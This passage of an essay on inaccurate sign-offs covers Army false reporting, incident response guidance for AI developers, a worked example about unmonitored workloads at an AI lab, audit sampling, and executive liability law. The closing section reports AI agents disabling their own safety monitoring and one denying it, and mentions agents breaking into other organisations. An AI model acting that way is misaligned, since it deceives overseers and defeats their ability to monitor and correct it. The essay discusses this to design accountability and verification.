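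To find out what officers reported instead, Wong and Gerras spoke to scores of them, from captains to former brigade commanders, and to some civilians. Many began by denying that they had ever submitted a false report. After about 20 minutes they would start to mention "fudging" or "checking the box", and then they gave examples more freely. One squad had its cleverest member take an online course nine times, once for each soldier. Officers routinely signed for counselling sessions that had not taken place, and made sure the invented dates were not on weekends. One captain had falsified a soldier's distance from a bomb blast so that nobody would evacuate a lieutenant with a possible brain injury while units were changing over.

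The people receiving these reports often knew they were unreliable, and some had written similar ones themselves. Wong and Gerras call the underlying process "ethical fading". After signing enough statements that nobody believes, officers stop seeing a signature as a moral choice. They then decide privately which requirements are trivial, and they disagree. Some thought it acceptable not to report a gun going off by accident, but others considered that a serious breach of discipline.

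The discussions cannot show how common false reporting was, because the officers were not a random sample and the researchers pressed them for specifics. They therefore do not support the claim that most officers "routinely lie". But people seldom invent admissions that damage them, and the training figures do not depend on the officers' candour. A commander who did nothing but mandatory training could have completed about 86 per cent of it, which is very close to the 85 per cent that Wong and Gerras think leaders should sometimes be satisfied to see reported.

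An overloaded safety checklist has the same effect. Suppose a release checklist has 60 items that take half an hour each, and the reviewer has two eight-hour days, enough to complete 32 items properly. If the form comes back with 60 ticks, whoever set the list and the deadline should have expected some of them to be false. They could have added up the time beforehand and allowed "not done" as an answer. Wong and Gerras would also reserve signatures for important matters and check the rest by sampling or auditing, so that a signature regains some of its meaning.

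### Stopping the damage and keeping the evidence

An organisation that discovers an inaccurate sign-off has several things to do before it judges anyone. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance that covers much of this early work for AI developers. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* sets out ten voluntary practices, grouped into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting, and none of them concerns disciplining staff. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI. They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or controls. A near miss is an event that fell short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

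**The first step is to stop relying on the statement**, even before anyone knows why it was wrong. Managers have to pause or protect whatever depended on it, and they need a list of everyone who used it, including people outside the company. Outsiders may otherwise wait a long time to be told. OpenAI told Australia about a breach of a government health portal 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of a security company. He objects that the agencies wrote their guidance mainly for laboratories, although the organisations the agents broke into were not training or testing AI agents. Managers should also correct the record by adding a dated note and leaving the original legible, since overwriting it destroys evidence and can look like concealment.

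A sign-off can also state what would make it invalid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings list the assumptions behind them and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. If a certificate of monitoring applied only to the workloads on an attached list, nobody could rely on it for a workload added the next day.

Resuming work requires a new sign-off, which can also be inaccurate. According to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary in National Law Review, the agencies want leaders to resume only when they are satisfied with the risk. Staff should confirm that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, replay the incident to see whether the stronger controls would have caught it, and document the remaining risk. Investigators can then see who approved the restart and why.

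**Staff should preserve the evidence on the same day**, because logs expire and dashboards update automatically. For AI incidents, the agencies recommend keeping tamper-proof, time-stamped logs and the relevant versions of the model. For a sign-off, investigators also need the form, its earlier drafts, the messages around it and the data as it stood when the person signed. These records help expose dishonest sign-offs and protect people who signed honestly. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile evidence-preservation rules with their privacy and deletion policies before an incident.

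**Different people should run the learning and disciplinary inquiries.** Investigators in the learning inquiry need candid answers to find out how the statement came to be false. Those running the disciplinary inquiry have to establish what one person did, and must tell that person the allegation and hear the reply. Both can use the records, but what someone tells the learning inquiry should stay there. The organisation should announce any exception for deliberate falsification before the interviews begin. An exception prevents a forger from obtaining immunity by confessing, but a forger will then probably say nothing, so the learning inquiry will have to depend on records in those cases.

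Lawyers may complicate this arrangement. National Law Review recommends that a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, to keep them confidential in later litigation. This protects the company but may keep the findings from the engineers who most need them. The company could restrict access to the legal advice and circulate a separate account of the facts, although it may be reluctant to write one if it expects a lawsuit.

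### Judging the signer and tracing the pressure

**Investigators should establish what the signer knew and could have checked.** This includes what information had reached the signer, what check was available, how long it would have taken, and whether anyone discouraged it. Kroll and colleagues recommend generally assuming that people acted in good faith on the information they had. That is a sensible starting point, provided investigators are willing to abandon it when they find contrary evidence, such as a copied spreadsheet. Forms can help by including a field for the basis of the sign-off, such as "I ran the query" or "the contractor told me". The organisation need not wait for the findings before correcting an untrue statement, because it is responsible for the statement whatever its employee knew, as under the American nuclear rules.

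Investigators should apply the **substitution test** by asking several peers separately, before telling them what happened, whether they would have signed. The signer passes if the peers would have signed too. Many of the Army officers would have passed, but, as at Sellafield, passing does not excuse a known falsehood.

**Investigators should trace the pressure upwards.** They should find out who set the deadline, who asked for the signature, which of the signer's superiors had heard contrary information, and what happened to the last person who refused to sign. Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure for Boeing's suppression of many safety activities around the new system on the 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that the system's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. An inquiry that looked only at Forkner's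 messages would not have explained why Boeing wanted regulators to accept that argument.

**Organisations should decide individual and organisational consequences separately.** If one meeting settles both, managers who have dismissed somebody may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and managers who have found a bad process may feel that they cannot fairly discipline anyone. An individual might face no action, coaching, loss of signing authority or dismissal. The organisation might add a check, move a deadline, hire staff or discipline a manager. Taking away signing authority need not be a punishment, since others may need a signer they can trust.

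### A worked example

Suppose the head of a monitoring team at an AI laboratory certifies that monitoring covers every tool-using workload, meaning any job where a model can run code, search the web or operate other software. The company relies on the certification to resume a large training run. A week later an engineer finds that 28 of the 400 workloads, or 7 per cent, have no monitoring. As far as anyone knows, no agent has done anything wrong. The gap would not be a control incident under the agencies' definition, though it might be a near miss.

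The first steps are the same whatever the team head knew. The company pauses the 28 workloads or connects them to the monitors, corrects the certificate, tells everyone who relied on it and searches the logs for that week. It also checks whether the team head's other certificates used the same source. After that, the response depends on why the certificate was wrong.

In the first version, the dashboard wrongly showed 100 per cent because it counted only workloads that engineers had registered, and nobody had registered these 28. The team head had used it for months without trouble and had no reason to doubt it. Most peers would have signed, so the team head deserves no sanction. The company should compare the dashboard with an independent list, such as the jobs it is paying to run, and recheck every other certificate based on it. If the team head had designed the dashboard, investigators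 would also ask how it had been tested.

In the second case, the team head assumed that new workloads came with monitoring switched on, as they had under an older system, and did not check, although a ten-minute query would have found the gap. The belief was sincere but had weak grounds, and Marx would probably treat relying on it as at-risk behaviour and respond with coaching. If other team heads always run the query, the problem may be largely this person's habit. If none of them do, coaching one will achieve little, and the company should require the query's results on the form.

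In the third case, the team head knew that the count was unfinished and asked for two more days. A director replied that the run could not wait and that everyone else had signed. The team head thought the coverage was probably complete, and signed. This is no longer a good-faith error, because the team head certified something while knowing that nobody had established it. But the director asked for a signature after hearing why it was premature, and may deserve the heavier sanction. Much depends on what the team head said, since "Two more days would be nice" is a weaker warning than "I have not counted the new workloads". The company also needs a form on which someone can certify the part they have checked, and a rule about who may then accept the rest of the risk.

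In the fourth case, the team head had a list of the 28 workloads and signed anyway, which is falsification. The company should withdraw the team head's signing authority at once, hold a fair hearing, and probably dismiss them if the hearing confirms the evidence. It should also audit their earlier certificates. It should still ask whether reporting the true figure of 93 per cent would have been acceptable, because a successor who expects trouble for reporting 93 may also write 100.

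The same 28 workloads went unmonitored in each version. If an agent in one of them had broken into another company, the laboratory would owe that company more, but under just culture the team head's sanction would stay the same.

### Why reporting needs an audit

In these examples an engineer found the gap by chance. To find such gaps regularly, an organisation can encourage people to report their own mistakes, check a sample of sign-offs, or do both.

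Suppose a company has 500 sign-offs in a year and 20 are wrong. If signers report 60 per cent of the wrong ones, the company learns of 12. If fear of punishment reduces reporting to 20 per cent, it learns of 4. Auditors who check a random 10 per cent of sign-offs, or 50, can expect to find about 2 wrong ones, assuming they recognise the errors.

Audits are therefore a poor substitute for reporting. The company would have to check 300 sign-offs to expect to find 12 errors through audits alone. Raising the reporting rate from 20 to 60 per cent reveals 8 more errors, while doubling the audit reveals about 2 more, some of which people would have reported anyway.

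But a company that has only self-reports cannot tell whether four reports mean that there were 4 errors and everyone was candid, or that there were 20 and most people kept quiet. The audit can distinguish these cases, because 2 errors in 50 suggests about 20 in 500. If people reported 4, the company can estimate that people report about one error in five. A single audit this small has about a 12 per cent chance of finding none of the 20 errors, so the company should combine several rounds before drawing conclusions.

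Auditors can also catch people who will never report themselves. Suppose 5 of the 20 wrong sign-offs are deliberate. A promise of leniency is unlikely to persuade the people responsible to come forward, but a 10 per cent audit has about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of the five. Someone who falsifies ten sign-offs has about a 65 per cent chance of having at least one checked. Checking every high-stakes sign-off and sampling the rest would improve the odds of catching the most serious falsifications.

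An internal audit cannot reassure outsiders if the company wants to mislead them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible. They recommend the second-lowest level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, which would give auditors more access to private information and make them rely less on what the company tells them. The proposal is fairly modest, given that the lead author works at an institute that promotes such audits.

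### Senior managers: certificates and reasonable steps

Audits can show that a sign-off was wrong, but the people who set the budget and the deadline may never have signed anything. American company law and British banking law differ in how they treat senior managers.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to certify the company's annual and quarterly reports personally. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially untrue statement, and that they have set up and evaluated controls that bring important information to them. Someone who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements can face ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if they do so wilfully.

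The criminal penalties depend on knowledge, which is as hard to prove in a boardroom as it was at Davis-Besse. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried for false certification under the act, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over the fraud. The certificate about controls makes ignorance a weaker defence, because an executive who has vouched for the system for reporting bad news cannot easily plead that none arrived. Many executives protect themselves by asking managers below them to sign certificates of their own. This can prompt real checks, but it can also lead each signatory to rely on the one below, as happened with the Nimrod.

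British banks have had a Senior Managers Regime since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can act against the manager by proving that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Regulators do not have to prove that the manager knew of the breach or signed anything. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea in 2016.

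In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under a related rule that also requires reasonable steps. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many of them could not use their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not made sure the bank had enough assurance that its main IT supplier was ready, and it did not have to show that he had lied about the supplier.

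In the worked example, a rule like the American certificate would mainly apply to the fourth version, where the signer knew the statement was false. The British duty could apply to an executive in any of the versions. It would be reasonable to ask the executive in charge of safety whether anyone had tested the dashboard, whether the deadline allowed time for a count, and whether a director could overrule a request for two more days. This approach covers the manager who cut the inspection team, whom someone using a decision tree would probably clear.

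Dekker's objection to words like "reasonable" also applies to this duty, which, like the role of duty holder, gives executives a motive to collect paperwork as proof of their diligence. The British duty still seems the more useful model for AI developers, because in most of the table's cases senior people could make a false statement likely without knowing that it was false. A personal certificate would also be useful for a few important claims, such as a statement that a model is safe to release, if the executive has time to examine the evidence.

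### Statements drafted by AI agents

All these rules assume that a person wrote the statement, or at least that someone can ask its author what they believed. AI agents can now inspect a system, fill in the checklist and draft the certificate. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened safety monitoring during their work and that one had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Whatever leads an agent to turn monitoring off may therefore also lead it to report wrongly that monitoring is on.

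Terms such as "good faith" and "falsification" do not fit an AI agent well, because they depend on what the author believed. Anthropic had to withdraw strong claims about what its models had believed during tests. Dismissal or a fine would not penalise an agent. A company can retrain or replace the agent, but that repairs the system, and a customer who relied on the agent's inaccurate statement still needs a person or company to be accountable for it.

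The person who signs an agent's draft should answer for adopting it, as they would for a junior colleague's report. Their defence is only as good as their reasons for trusting that agent on that kind of question. Having compared its past reports with independent records is a reasonable basis for trust, but fluent text is a very weak one, particularly after OpenAI's disclosure. The manager who decided to let agents draft certificates is responsible for whether signers have the time and tools to check them. The developer's share of responsibility is less settled, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

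In their guidance, the agencies ask investigators to verify key facts with humans and cross-check them with models from a different family than the original, according to National Law Review. A model from the same family may share the original's faults, so its agreement is weaker evidence. TechRadar's contributor, whose company sells security services, would treat an agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence, and rely on logs kept by the system the agent acted on. In the worked example, a signer could compare the agent's list of monitored workloads with the monitors' own records and the company's computing bills.

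Using agents also changes what an auditor can infer from one error. When 20 people each make one mistake, finding one is little help in finding the other 19. When one agent drafts all 500 certificates, the same fault may recur in many of them, so a single error is a reason to recheck everything the agent drafted on that subject. A promise of leniency may persuade a nervous employee to report a mistake, but a company has no reason to expect it to work on an agent. The company has to measure how often the agent's reports are accurate instead.

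An agent could draft those 500 certificates in an afternoon, but a person who spent ten minutes checking each would need more than 83 hours, about two working weeks. If the company wants all 500 signed by the next morning, the signer will sign them without having had time to check them properly, and the company will have put the signer in the same position as the Army's company commanders.
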